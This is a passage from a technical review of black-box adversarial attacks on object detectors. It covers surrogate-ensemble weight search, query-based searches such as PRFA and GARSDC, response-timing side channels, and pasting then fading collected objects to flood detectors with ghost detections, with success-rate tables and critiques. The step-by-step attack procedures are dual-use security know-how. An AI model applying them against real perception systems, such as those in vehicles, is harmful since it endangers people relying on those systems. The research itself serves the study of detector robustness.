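Balancing only restored the pair's success rate to about that of Faster R-CNN alone. Averaged over five unseen detectors, the rates were 27.9% for the balanced pair and 28.7% for Faster R-CNN. Success rose much more when Cai and colleagues also adjusted the weights to suit the target. With five queries, the pair's average rose to 48.7%, and with five surrogates the average reached 67.7%. Replacing YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR as a surrogate also helped, raising success on RetinaNet from 66.9% to 74.9% at a budget of 20.

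The method for adjusting the weights comes from Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, who call it BASES. It works as follows:

1. The attacker gives every surrogate the same weight and computes an image that minimises the weighted sum of their losses.
2. If the image fails on the target, the attacker raises one weight slightly, computes a new image, then lowers the same weight and computes another.
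3. The target receives both images, and the attacker keeps the weights that worked better.
4. The attacker moves on to the next weight and repeats the comparison until an image succeeds or the queries run out.

The attacker therefore searches over two to five weights instead of more than a million pixel values. Cai and colleagues tried to hide stop signs from detectors in 100 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16 and at most 50 queries per image. With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, the first perturbed image hid the sign from RetinaNet 27% of the time. Adjusting the weights raised this to 81%, with an average of 8.5 queries. With five surrogates, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on RetinaNet, RepPoints and Deformable DETR, with an average of about two queries.

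The same pair of surrogates, or Faster R-CNN alone, appears in enough of these experiments to compare the results on one target.

| Attack on RetinaNet | Surrogates | Budget | Answers from RetinaNet | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling with helpers | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | 10 | up to 6 | 22.6% |
| Relabelling, zero-query | Faster R-CNN | 10 | none | 23.2% |
| Relabelling, balanced weights | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | 10 | none used to adjust weights | 30.9% |
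| Relabelling, balanced and adjusted weights | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | 10 | up to 5 | 53.2% |
| Hiding, equal weights | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | 16 | none used to adjust weights | 27% |
| Hiding, adjusted weights | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | 16 | up to 50 | 81% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the hiding attack has a larger budget and the zero-query attack must also pass the context check. Still, an attack computed on these surrogates fooled RetinaNet less than a third of the time without feedback from the target, so the high success rates depended on that feedback.

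In BASES, that feedback was the stop sign's confidence score. A ghost attacker has no such score at the start, so if neither of two images produces a ghost, the attacker cannot tell which weights are better. Adjusting weights may still work better than changing pixels at random, because every image in the search already works well against the surrogates and could produce a ghost on the target.

None of these success rates measures the creation of an object on empty background. The zero-query and balanced-ensemble attacks relabel existing objects, and BASES hides them. The context-aware attack sometimes inserts phantom helper objects, but its success rate depends only on the relabelled object, so turning a bird into a table counted as a success even if the phantom chair meant to accompany it never appeared.

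Relabelling and creation are not fully distinct in the context-aware and balanced-ensemble studies. An attack succeeds if the target reports a table that overlaps the bird enough, even if it still reports the bird as well. Some of the successes could therefore be new boxes on top of real objects, but none are in an empty part of the scene.

### Why floods might transfer less well

Relabelling is easier because the target detector already has a strong candidate detection on the bird, while on an empty stretch of road the attack must first create one. This may explain the difference. The context-aware attack would have been a good way to test this, since it tries to add phantom objects and relabel real ones in the same image. Counting how often the phantom helper objects appeared on the unseen detectors would have given a transfer rate for individual ghosts.

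A flood also has to create thousands of objects within one perturbation budget. Cai and colleagues warn that too many helpers may weaken the effect on the main object, but in their experiment the first few helpers raised the success rate considerably, and it then levelled off at four or five. In their zero-query study, the attack succeeded less often when it pushed the main object and a nearby one towards different labels, so they gave overlapping objects the same label. Neither result is much help in predicting how an attack would perform with 20,000 ghosts.

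The large number of ghosts should also help the attacker. If each of 24,000 ghosts had an independent 1% chance of appearing on the target, about 240 extra candidates would still enter NMS. For almost none to appear, either the chance must be far below 1% or the ghosts must tend to fail together, as they might if they all rely on the same peculiarity of the surrogate. *Overload* omits the candidate counts, which matter because 240 candidates and none would point to different explanations.

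Many of the ghosts may be too weak to transfer. The logarithmic version of the *Overload* objective pushes hardest on the weakest candidates, so it does less to strengthen a ghost that has already passed the threshold. A ghost that scores 0.30 on the surrogate disappears if it scores only 0.20 on the target. If weak ghosts are the problem, lowering the target's confidence threshold should bring many of them back, but the appendix doesn't describe such a test.

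Different default thresholds probably don't explain the failure within the YOLOv5 family, since its models normally run with the same settings. They could matter more between families. An image computed against a threshold of 0.25 would produce ghost objects more easily on PyTorch's Faster R-CNN, which has a default of 0.05, than on a detector with a higher threshold.

A different duplicate filter may be less of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector that used soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. In one version of the attack, every box the detector reported was false. But they used only one photograph and computed the attack for that same detector, so they did not test transfer to a new model.

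The arrangement of candidates cannot explain the failure within YOLOv5 either, because the models in *Overload* had the same candidate limit. Between architectures, the relabelling results suggest that a different arrangement does not always prevent transfer. DETR and Deformable DETR fill a fixed set of slots, unlike Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, yet the context-aware attack, with helpers and a budget of 10, succeeded in 20.2% of cases on DETR and 39.2% on Deformable DETR, tied for the highest rate among the six targets. However, a relabelling attack needs only one suitable candidate near the object, while a flood depends on thousands of them.

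Adding more surrogates of the same kind may not remove all the limits on transfer. Cai and colleagues also tried their detector attacks on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Images computed on an ensemble of detectors had little effect on the segmentation model, and those computed on segmentation models had almost none on the detector. Images computed on both kinds of model worked on an unseen detector and an unseen segmentation model. Surrogates apparently need to resemble the target in certain respects, but it is unclear which ones matter for ghosts.

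The negative result in *Overload* therefore applies only to floods transferred within one family of detectors. It does not cover a single ghost, or a flood computed on several varied detectors and tested on another. The relabelling results give some reason to try such a flood, but most of their improvement came from querying the target, and a ghost attacker learns little from queries until at least one ghost appears in the output. *Steal Now and Attack Later* obtains its first visible ghosts by inserting objects collected beforehand with other models.

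## Query experiments: searching with the detector's own answers

An attacker can also work without a surrogate by altering an image, sending it to the target and using the detector's output to choose the next alteration. The searches that adjusted the weights of several surrogates needed only a few queries, because every image sent already fooled another model. A search that starts from an ordinary photograph can take thousands of queries, and an operator may notice so many near-identical images.

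### Two basic searches

Gradient estimation takes the finite difference in many directions at once. The attacker makes n copies of the image, adds a different random pattern uᵢ to each and records how much the measured value f changes. The estimate is the average of the patterns, each weighted by its effect:

g = (1 / n) Σᵢ uᵢ (f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x)) / h

To hide the parked car, the attacker uses the detector's confidence in the car as f. If one pattern lowers f from 0.91 to 0.90 and another raises it to 0.93, the attacker moves the image towards the first pattern and, twice as strongly, away from the second. If f is instead the number of ghosts and none of the copies contains one, every difference is zero, so the estimate is zero too. A common version of this method is natural evolution strategies (NES).

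Random search compares two images instead of computing a direction. Square Attack, a widely used example, changes the pixels in a randomly placed square, queries the model and keeps the change only if the result improves. If the count stays the same, neither image ranks as better, so the search would discard a change that raised the score of the shadow on the wall from 0.22 to 0.24. If it kept ties instead, it would keep that change, but also one that lowered the score to 0.20.

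The one advantage of random search for creating ghosts is that it takes large steps. Gradient estimation usually compares the image with slightly altered copies, while a large square at the full perturbation budget might raise a candidate's score from 0.10 to above 0.25 in a single step. The attacker can then find a ghost by chance and, if the detector returns scores, use the ghost's score to guide the rest of the search.

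### Hiding objects with up to 4,000 queries

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried both kinds of search on detectors in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*. Their own method, PRFA, is a random search that they describe as the first query-based black-box attack on object detection. The attacker sees the boxes that survive NMS and the score of each box's top class.

Ghosts are not a goal of PRFA. It succeeds when no reported box has both the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object. A ghost person on the wall makes no difference to that condition. PRFA works as follows:

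1. It uses the detector's own boxes to find the areas around objects, because white-box attacks concentrate their changes there.
2. It places squares in those areas at random. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, the first squares are about 143 pixels wide, and they shrink as the search goes on.
3. It reverses the sign of the change in half of each square, which makes the detector more likely to split the region into several wrong boxes.
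4. It changes up to four squares per query at the start and later only one.
5. It keeps the changes if they reduce the overlap between reported and real boxes or, for boxes that score below 0.90, the score.

The large squares should suppress an object's duplicate boxes along with its best one.

The printed formula also uses the highest score among the other classes, which a detector that returns only the top class would not provide. PRFA may therefore need slightly more access to the detector than its description suggests.

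Liang and colleagues attacked 100 COCO photographs with a budget of about 13 and roughly 4,000 queries per image. They measured success by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the reported boxes match the real objects more closely, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Search | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
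| NES (gradient estimation) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| ZO-SignSGD (gradient estimation) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| SignHunter (estimates only signs) | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Square Attack (random search) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| PRFA (random search) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Gradient estimation had almost no effect, even though the attacker was trying to hide visible objects and could watch their scores. One likely reason is that 4,000 queries are very few for an image with more than two million colour values. An attacker trying to create ghosts this way would have to search as many values with less feedback.

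PRFA clearly beat Square Attack only on Faster R-CNN, and it did slightly worse on FCOS. Restricting the squares to areas around objects made little difference on Faster R-CNN, lowering mAP to 0.26, compared with 0.28 when squares could be placed anywhere in the image. Even PRFA used most of the queries it was allowed, averaging between 2,949 and 3,500 per image.

PRFA's altered images also worked on detectors it had not queried. Images it made by querying Faster R-CNN lowered ATSS's mAP from 0.54 to 0.30. Three transfer methods with white-box access to Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's mAP to 0.05 or less, but ATSS still scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on their images. PRFA therefore did more damage to ATSS despite being weaker against Faster R-CNN, possibly because its coarse rectangles depend less on the details of one network.

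### False detections as a second objective

GARSDC, the successor to PRFA, does try to create false detections. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) present it in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* as a genetic algorithm with two objectives, reducing correct detections and increasing false ones. They reason that when an attack suppresses a correct box, false detections can keep another correct box from replacing it. They also mention that many false objects could make a driving system fail.

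Their definition of a false detection includes more than ghost objects. It covers every reported box that does not match a real object of the same class with an IoU above 0.5, including a car labeled "truck" or a badly placed box around the cyclist.

For each reported box, let m be the score of the reported class minus the highest score of any other class. With the equal weights that Liang and colleagues used, the attack minimises

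½ × (sum of m over correct detections) − ½ × (sum of m over false detections)

Suppose, using invented scores, that the detector reports only the parked car, with 0.91 for "car" and 0.03 for the next class. Then m is 0.88 and the objective is 0.44. If a ghost person appears on the wall with a score of 0.30 and a next-best class at 0.05, the ghost's m is 0.25 and the objective falls to 0.315. But if the ghost scores only 0.24, the detector doesn't report it, so the objective stays at 0.44, the same as if the ghost scored 0.10. GARSDC can strengthen and protect existing ghosts, but this formula doesn't help it find the first one.

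GARSDC is partly a transfer attack, because its search starts from perturbations computed on other models. Before sending any queries, the attacker computes one perturbation on Faster R-CNN and another on SSD, with 20 steps each. The two models have different kinds of backbone, which gives the search two different starting points.

The search then picks a random patch of the image, divides it into four parts and compares the two perturbations in each part. It copies some of the stronger one's values into the weaker one and changes others at random. When scoring a patch, the algorithm gives more weight to reported boxes that overlap it, so detections across the street have little effect on the score of a change near the car. An image classifier could not provide this local feedback.

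The attacker must see the detector's boxes, labels and scores, and the formula again uses the scores of classes the detector did not choose. The attacker must also know which objects are really there, which they can tell by looking at the photograph.

With the same budget as PRFA and at most 4,000 queries, GARSDC lowered mAP by a further 0.12 on average across six detectors. ATSS fell from 0.20 with PRFA to 0.04, and YOLOX from 0.31 to 0.23. The average number of queries ranged from 1,837 to 3,106 per image, about 980 fewer than PRFA needed. (The abstract describes this as a reduction "by about 1000 times", which is a mistake for about 1,000 queries.)

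The objective for false detections accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When Liang and colleagues changed only PRFA's objective, mAP fell from 0.31 to 0.27 on the detector GFL and to 0.28 on YOLOX. When they changed only the starting point, using a perturbation from one surrogate, mAP fell to 0.21 on GFL but did not fall on YOLOX. The full method lowered mAP to 0.16 on GFL and 0.23 on YOLOX.

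None of these figures is a count of ghosts, and mAP is a poor substitute for one. Suppose a set of photographs contains ten cars, and the detector finds all of them with scores above 0.9. If an attack adds 100 ghost cars with scores of 0.3, average precision for cars stays at 1, because the measure ranks detections by score and all the real cars come first. If it instead adds ten ghosts that score higher than every real car, average precision falls to 0.5. mAP could also fall sharply without any ghosts if the detector missed the real cars. Liang and colleagues do report seeing many small false objects in their example images.

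GARSDC had already made extra false detections an explicit objective of a black-box attack when *Steal Now and Attack Later* appeared in 2024, so the later study is not the first black-box work on making objects appear in the broad sense. It may still be the first in which ghosts are the whole aim and success depends on the number of added objects. In GARSDC, false detections are one of two ways to make the detector less accurate.

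### Adding one detection, with and without scores

Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, measured the creation of new detections separately from hiding and relabelling. Their method, BlackCAtt, first looks for a small set of pixels that is enough by itself to produce a detection. It does this by covering parts of the image and checking whether the detector still reports the object. For YOLO, about 62% of these sets extended beyond the object's box.

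The basic version of BlackCAtt uses only the labels and boxes the detector returns. It adds noise to the selected pixels, inside the box, outside it or both, and tries different strengths and arrangements without measuring whether a failed attempt came close. When one of them produces a new detection, it searches for a weaker or smaller change that does the same, much as hard-label attacks on classifiers start from a successful change and make it less visible.

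Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested this on COCO photographs in which the detector had reported exactly one object. They limited how different the altered image could look, as measured by a neural network trained to compare images. Within that limit, BlackCAtt added a detection to YOLO's output in 48% to 53% of cases, depending on the version. Noise around the edge of the object's box succeeded in 23% of cases, and noise over the whole image in less than 1%.

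Attackers who could also see scores did better. The following results are for YOLO, with at most 3,500 iterations per image. Sparse-RS is allowed to change only 0.5% of the image, while the other attacks have a limit on the total change.

| Attack with scores | Added a detection | Average queries for adding | Removed the detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 79.2% | 107 | 27.7% |
| Square Attack, selected pixels only | 70.4% | 23 | 24.0% |
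| PRFA | 55.6% | 76 | 17.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 88.2% | 104 | 76.9% |

Scores, or the searches that scores make possible, clearly help the attacker. No label-only version reached 33% for any of the three goals, even under a total-change limit two and a half times as large as Square Attack's. The gap is large, though the comparison between the two levels of access is not exact because the search methods and limits differ.

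The query counts appear to leave out failed attempts. Square Attack failed on about a fifth of the images, and if each failure had used all 3,500 iterations, the average could not be 107. Including the failures at one query per iteration would raise the average to roughly 1,000 queries per success. The average of 23 also leaves out the roughly 2,125 additional model calls per image needed to find the selected pixels. The attacker can reuse those pixels for other goals, but for a single ghost, selecting them makes the attack less visible without reducing the total number of model calls.

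Adding a detection was easier than removing one. The difference was even larger on RT-DETR, where Square Attack added a detection in 93.9% of cases, with an average of 19 queries, and removed one in only 8.1%. In many images, large random changes must have produced a new detection almost directly, because 19 queries are far too few to follow a slope through more than a million colour values. This would explain why ghosts were easy to add even though the attacker cannot see their scores, which was expected to make them hard to create. Even one round of noise on the selected pixels inside the box, with a single query per image and no search, added detections to 740 of the YOLO photographs.

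This is probably because any new detection counts. An image has thousands of candidates, and the attacker needs only one to cross the threshold and doesn't have to know which. Making a stop sign appear on a particular stretch of road depends on a few candidates, while flooding the detector requires many to cross together. That would also explain why the random patterns in *Phantom Sponges* failed to flood a detector while random squares here often produced one extra box.

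Some of the new detections may be mislabeled real objects rather than ghosts on empty background. In one of the paper's examples, YOLO first reported a car with confidence 0.54. After the attack, it reported the car at 0.27 and two trucks at 0.35 and 0.31. The truck labels are wrong, but the vehicle is real. Other new detections may be correct, because a photograph with a single detection often contains other objects that the detector narrowly missed, and a small change could bring one of them above the threshold.

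It is unclear how well the attacks work when the detector already reports several objects. Navaratnarajah and colleagues say that results on 200 such images were similar to their main results, but in their supplement they call the task highly challenging and report that Square Attack added a detection only 17.3% of the time. The same results include a rate of 0.1%, which is impossible with 200 images. The 17.3% figure is correct if they tested 1,000 images, but if they tested 200 and divided by 1,000 by mistake, the true rate is 86.5%, close to the result for images with one object.

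### Learning a patch from scores

Gradient estimation can work well when the attacker changes fewer pixels and has a score to guide the search. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses it in PatchBandit, which covers part of the image with a square patch of any colours, with no limit on how much each pixel changes. The attacker sees boxes, labels and scores, and tries only to suppress the class that the detector originally reported with the highest confidence, not to create ghosts.

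In each round, PatchBandit chooses a position for the patch based on how well similar positions have worked so far. It then tries random variations of the patch and measures how far each lowers the target class's confidence. The NES update moves the patch towards the variations that lowered confidence most. If several rounds bring no progress, PatchBandit enlarges the patch. An attack succeeds only if the confidence drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below.

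PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, but only 0.9% for Faster R-CNN. A patch covering 0.9% measures 40 by 40 pixels and has 4,800 colour values, compared with more than two million in the PRFA experiments, where NES barely worked.

The paper gives inconsistent median query counts for two detectors. For YOLOv5, the median is 1,079 in the main results but 49 in the text and a later comparison. For Faster R-CNN, it is 177 in one place and 8 in another. The larger number is about 22 times the smaller in both cases, so the smaller may count rounds, each of which uses many queries. For YOLOS, the paper consistently gives 290. The claim that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier patch attack depends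 on the figure of 49. With 1,079, the factor would be about 100.

If the goal were to create a ghost person instead, every variation of the patch would get a reward of zero until the detector reported a person. PatchBandit therefore gives a good idea of what a query attack can do once a score is visible, but it doesn't provide a way to get the first detection, which a ghost attacker needs.

### Response time as an extra output

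The attacker can also measure how long each query takes. Biton and colleagues used these timings to hide objects from a YOLOv3 detector that returned no confidence scores. Gu and colleagues distinguish such timing side channels from latency attacks, because an attacker can learn from the running time without increasing it.

The method relies on a link between the detector's confidence and its response time. When the detector is confident about an object, more of the overlapping boxes on it pass the threshold, so NMS has more boxes to process. If the attacker makes a car slightly harder to recognise, the detector may still report one car, but ten boxes might enter NMS instead of fifteen, making the response a little faster.

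Biton and colleagues first measured how strong this link was. They cropped 1,500 COCO photographs to a single object each and compared the time NMS took with the number of boxes it received. The rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean that sorting the images by time and by number of boxes gave the same order. They then strengthened the signal by tiling copies of the same object into one larger image, which raised the correlation to 0.86 with a 3 by 3 grid and 0.90 with a 7 by 7 grid.

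An outside attacker can time only the whole response, not NMS alone. To estimate the NMS time, Biton and colleagues sent the detector black images of 78 different sizes. These images contain no objects, so the neural network takes up almost all of the response time, and the attacker can work out how long the network takes for an image of any size. Subtracting that from an image's total response time gives an estimate of its NMS time.

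The hiding attack crops the object and repeats the following steps until the detector no longer reports it:

1. It makes 20 randomly altered versions of the object.
2. It tiles each version into a larger image, sends it to the detector and measures the response time.
3. It moves the object's pixels towards the versions that got faster responses and away from those that got slower ones.

Each round therefore takes at least 21 timed queries, including one for the current version. Using 280 images, Biton and colleagues compared the attack with a version that ignored time and checked only whether the detector still reported the object. The timed attack hid objects with significantly smaller changes to the image. The comparison did not cover the number of queries, so it does not show that timing makes an attack faster.

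The label-only version was also a rather weak baseline. As long as the detector reports the object in all 20 altered versions, every version gets the same rating, and the attack moves in an essentially random direction. This is the flat count problem again, now in a hiding attack. Using timing gives the versions different ratings. A stronger label-only attack, such as one that follows a classifier's decision boundary, might have narrowed the gap.

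Biton and colleagues also measured the times remotely, with a client that sent images over a virtual private network to a server running YOLOv3. The correlation between estimated time and number of boxes was only slightly lower than on the local machine. But they ran both the client and the server themselves, and they left the effect of network traffic to future work. A commercial service that handles many customers' requests at once on several machines would probably add much more noise. An attacker could repeat each measurement and average the results, but this would take more queries.

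An attacker could use timing to tell whether NMS removed a new ghost or the ghost was too weak to pass the threshold, since only a ghost that passes adds work. This would help a latency attacker most, because the attack is meant to increase running time. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe a black-box attack on language models that targeted latency directly and made Microsoft Azure's translation service respond 6,000 times more slowly. Biton and colleagues did not try to create ghosts, so their experiments don't show how well this would work on a detector.

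The timing signal may also be much weaker in faster software. Biton and colleagues used a plain greedy NMS that was very slow on crowded images. In another of their experiments, with images tiled in a 5 by 5 grid, NMS took at least 75 seconds for 6.8% of the training photographs. With the faster code in *Overload*, thousands of candidates could add as little as two milliseconds, so the time saved by removing a single ghost would be practically impossible to measure. Detectors that don't use NMS, such as DETR or YOLO26 with its default head, don't have this signal.

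## Experiments that insert previously collected objects

A query search works well once the detector has reported a ghost, but before that it has very little feedback to guide it. In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by first pasting pictures of other objects, such as dogs or bottles, into the street photograph, so the detector reports extra objects from the first query. The attacker then makes the pasted pictures fainter for as long as the detector still reports them. Hard-label attacks on classifiers similarly start from a visibly different image and work back towards the original.

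The name comes from "steal now, decrypt later", a threat in cryptography that the US standards institute NIST calls "harvest now, decrypt later". NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* explains that an adversary can intercept encrypted messages today and store them until a quantum computer can break the encryption. The ghost attacker also collects objects first and uses them later, but the comparison is loose because the objects aren't secret and the attacker can take them from public photographs without contacting the target.

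### Building the collection

The attacker runs photographs from a public dataset, such as COCO or Open Images, through a detector and cuts out the objects it detects. Incorrect detections, such as a tree stump labeled as a bear, are also useful because the attacker wants detections of any kind.

Crops that the target has already recognised are the safest choice, but a commercial service charges for queries and limits their rate. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest running private detectors and keeping the objects on which several of them agree. They also recommend cropping the photographs in different ways to get objects at several sizes, as well as parts of objects that a detector recognises on their own. Smaller crops leave fewer pixels to hide later. The attacker can also distort the crops' colours and discard any that the detector no longer recognises, because the fading stage will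 distort their colours too.

One collection works for any number of target images until the operator changes the model. The attacker can check for a change by sending the same picture at different times and comparing the results.

The stored pieces, which Gu and colleagues call "adversarial components", are mostly ordinary pictures of objects rather than computed perturbations. This may be why they work on more than one detector.

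### One query for every cell

If an attacker adds 25 objects one at a time, each object may take several queries, because detectors often ignore a pasted object and the attacker has to try different crops and positions until one registers. The order of insertion also affects the result, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which order is best.

Chen and colleagues organise the search by position instead. The attacker divides the image into a grid, pastes randomly chosen crops into the cells and sends the whole image to the detector. The returned boxes show which cells contain detections. The attacker then replaces the crops in cells with too few detections and leaves the other crops in place. The attacker also restores the original content of some cells at random, because otherwise the crops would soon cover the entire image.

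For example, suppose the grid has 64 cells and a random crop has a one in three chance of producing a detection (both numbers are invented). The first query tests 64 crops and finds about 21 that work. The attacker replaces the crops in the other 43 cells, and the second query finds about 14 more. Finding those 35 crops by testing one crop per query would take about 105 queries. Over a whole attack of 4,000 queries, the attacker can test every cell 4,000 times, compared with about 62 times if each query tested only one cell.

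The grid also lets the attacker see a separate result for each cell instead of a single yes or no for the whole flood. The attacker records how many objects each crop produced and how far its colours are from the original. The attacker then picks, for each cell, the crop that changes the colours least among those the detector reports with enough confidence.

All of this assumes that the cells don't affect one another. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, showed that this is only roughly true. When they pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around, the detector sometimes missed it and once called it a chair. The detector also mislabeled or stopped detecting objects that the elephant did not touch.

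To measure this, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the boxes of the original objects before and after. They counted a lost or relabelled object as having no overlap. Among the positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below 0.5 in 4.5% of cases and below 0.95 in 9%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the features that a detector uses for one box also depend on pixels well outside it. Second, NMS can spread an effect from one box to another. If a pasted object hides a box, a neighbour which that box had been suppressing may reappear and suppress another box in turn.

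A single pasted object therefore rarely disturbs distant detections much, but the grid attack changes many cells at once. A crop that worked in one query may fail in the next because of a new crop three cells away. The attack can tolerate some of these errors because it retests every cell with each query.

### Fading the objects

At this point the image contains a lot of extra objects, but anyone can see them. The attacker has to bring the change to every pixel within the budget without losing the detections.

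Cutting off each change at the limit can destroy an object. For example, a dog pasted onto a wall with a colour value of 120 might have an ear, fur and white chest with values of 130, 200 and 240. With a limit of 32, the highest value allowed is 152, so the ear stays at 130 but the fur and chest both become 152 and merge. With a limit of 8, all three become 128, and the dog turns into a flat patch that barely differs from the wall.

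The attacker could instead shrink all the changes by the same factor. At a budget of 32, the three parts would differ from the wall by about 3, 21 and 32, which preserves the pattern but leaves the dog faint. At a budget of 8, they would differ by 1, 5 and 8.

Chen and colleagues combine several such operations. The attacker adjusts the strength and average colour of changes within the limit to suit the background, and shrinks changes that exceed the limit or cancels them at randomly chosen pixels. If the detector still reports the dog after the attacker restores some pixels, the detection did not depend on changing them.

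The limit also tightens gradually. In each round, the altered image x′ has to satisfy

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ d · ε

where x is the original image, ε is the final budget and d is a tolerance that shrinks over time. If d started at 4 with a budget of 32, the attacker could at first change each value by up to 128, and by only 32 once d had reached 1. When a cell loses its object, it gets a new crop. The attacker also saves the results for each value of d, so if too many objects disappear at a tighter limit, the attacker can return to the earlier image and try again with different random choices.

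As printed, the procedure runs the detector on the original photograph in every round of this stage. This must be a slip for the altered photograph, since the detector's output would otherwise never change. The procedure also checks only whether a cell still contains an object. Tracking the scores of the fading objects might improve the attack, but only against a detector that reports scores.

### Results on six detectors

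Chen and colleagues chose 100 target images at random from COCO and Open Images and used 640-by-640-pixel images throughout. They allowed up to 4,000 queries per image, about the same as in the PRFA and GARSDC experiments. An attack succeeded if it added more than 20 objects to the detector's output. The success rates with crops from COCO were as follows.

| Budget | YOLOv8 | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | DETR | SSD300 |
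|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 15% | 12% | 9% | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| 24 | 42% | 29% | 22% | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| 32 | 81% | 49% | 37% | 35% | 29% | 0% |

Excluding SSD300, the average success rate falls from about 46% at a budget of 32 to 25% at 24, 11% at 16 and 4% at 8. Chen and colleagues say this happens because very small changes produce too weak a signal in the detector, and because the random search picks up some false signals. The example of the dog on the wall fits this explanation, since hardly any of the dog is left at a budget of 8.

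With only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 72% to 88% for YOLOv8 at a budget of 32, and 26% to 45% for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv8 was clearly easier to flood than the others, but the order of RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and DETR could well be due to chance. Although the measured rates for SSD300 were zero, its true rate could be 3%.

Success also depends on the photograph. In one example, Chen and colleagues could hardly find an object to match the almost completely black upper part of an image, whereas they could place ghosts anywhere in an image full of varied colours. Black areas also leave the attacker only half the usual range in which to draw an object, because colour values cannot be negative and a value of 0 can only rise.

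Chen and colleagues report that white-box attacks always succeed under the same criterion of more than 20 added objects, with fewer steps and a smaller budget. They don't break this result down by detector, so it is unclear whether it includes SSD300. But even on YOLOv8, the black-box attack needed a budget of 32 to reach 81% success. Starting with visible objects solves the problem of the flat count, but it doesn't make up for the missing scores of rejected candidates.

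### Why SSD and DETR resisted

On SSD300, all of the ghosts disappear before the image comes within the budget. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the ghosts, since SSD is poor at recognising small objects. Their attack gives priority to crops that produce several detections in one cell, and those detections have to be small. The fading stage also tends to break up a large object into several smaller ones.

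This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that SSD resists this version of the attack rather than ghost objects in general. *Overload* produced 300 to 1,000 candidates on SSD with white-box access. Repeating the attack with larger cells and one large object in each would test the explanation directly, but none of the reported experiments does this.

Image size may also have contributed. SSD300 takes input of 300 by 300 pixels. If it shrank the altered images from 640 pixels to 300, a ghost 60 pixels wide would become about 28 pixels wide and lose fine detail. Chen and colleagues name resizing as a general weakness of their attack, because different altered images can shrink to the same small one and waste queries, but they don't connect it with the SSD result.

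Their explanation for DETR is that its cells influence one another more. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weigh information from the whole image, so a new crop in one corner can affect the detection of an object in another. This conflicts with the assumption that the attacker can judge each cell separately.

The evidence for this is weaker. At a budget of 32, DETR was only six images behind Faster R-CNN, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found effects at a distance in detectors that don't rely on attention. DETR is also comparatively weak on small objects, so the explanation for SSD could also apply to it. Comparing how often a new crop removes a detection in a distant cell on DETR and on Faster R-CNN would help settle the question.

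### Crops from another detector

If crops only worked on the detector used to find them, the attacker would have to build the entire collection by querying the target. Chen and colleagues tested whether crops also work on other detectors by varying the source of the crops, with a budget of 32.

| Source of the crops | YOLOv8 | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, found by the target | 81% | 49% | 37% | 35% | 29% |
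| ImageNet, found by the target | 81% | 47% | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| COCO, found by YOLOv8 | 81% | 43% | 32% | 31% | 29% |
| Found by Google's Vision service | 83% | 52% | 39% | 36% | 28% |

When YOLOv8 collected the crops instead of the target detector, attack success fell by six points on FCOS, five on RetinaNet and four on Faster R-CNN, and did not change on DETR. The YOLOv8 column cannot show a drop because the collector and the target are the same model. The average drop of under four points is small for a sample of 100 images, although success fell on three of the four other detectors.

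The last row is harder to interpret because its five figures are identical to those in the main results for crops from Open Images. The two descriptions may refer to the same experiment, or someone may have copied one set of numbers into the wrong table. Until that is clear, the row with crops found by YOLOv8 is better evidence that an attacker can collect objects with one model and use them to attack another.

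The size of the collection made little difference either. As Chen and colleagues gathered crops from more photographs, the success rate rose from 81% to 84% on YOLOv8 and from 35% to 37% on Faster R-CNN. They consider about 500 photographs enough, and a single data-centre GPU can process that many in under an hour. The extra photographs probably help so little because they contain more of the same colours. COCO has many photographs of grass, trees and baseball fields, but crops from these do not blend into a black sky.

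These results differ sharply from those for computed perturbations, which failed to transfer even between sizes of YOLOv5 in *Overload*. Pictures might transfer better because two detectors trained to find dogs will usually both recognise a photograph of a dog, whatever other features they have learned. A computed perturbation may instead rely on a peculiarity of one model.

But the comparison is uneven, because a transfer attack sends the target a finished image, while this attacker can still use up to 4,000 queries to choose crops and fade them for the specific target. The experiment shows that the collected objects can be reused against other detectors, but it doesn't test whether the finished images can. A test of that would add faded objects to images to attack YOLOv8, then run FCOS or RetinaNet on the same images.

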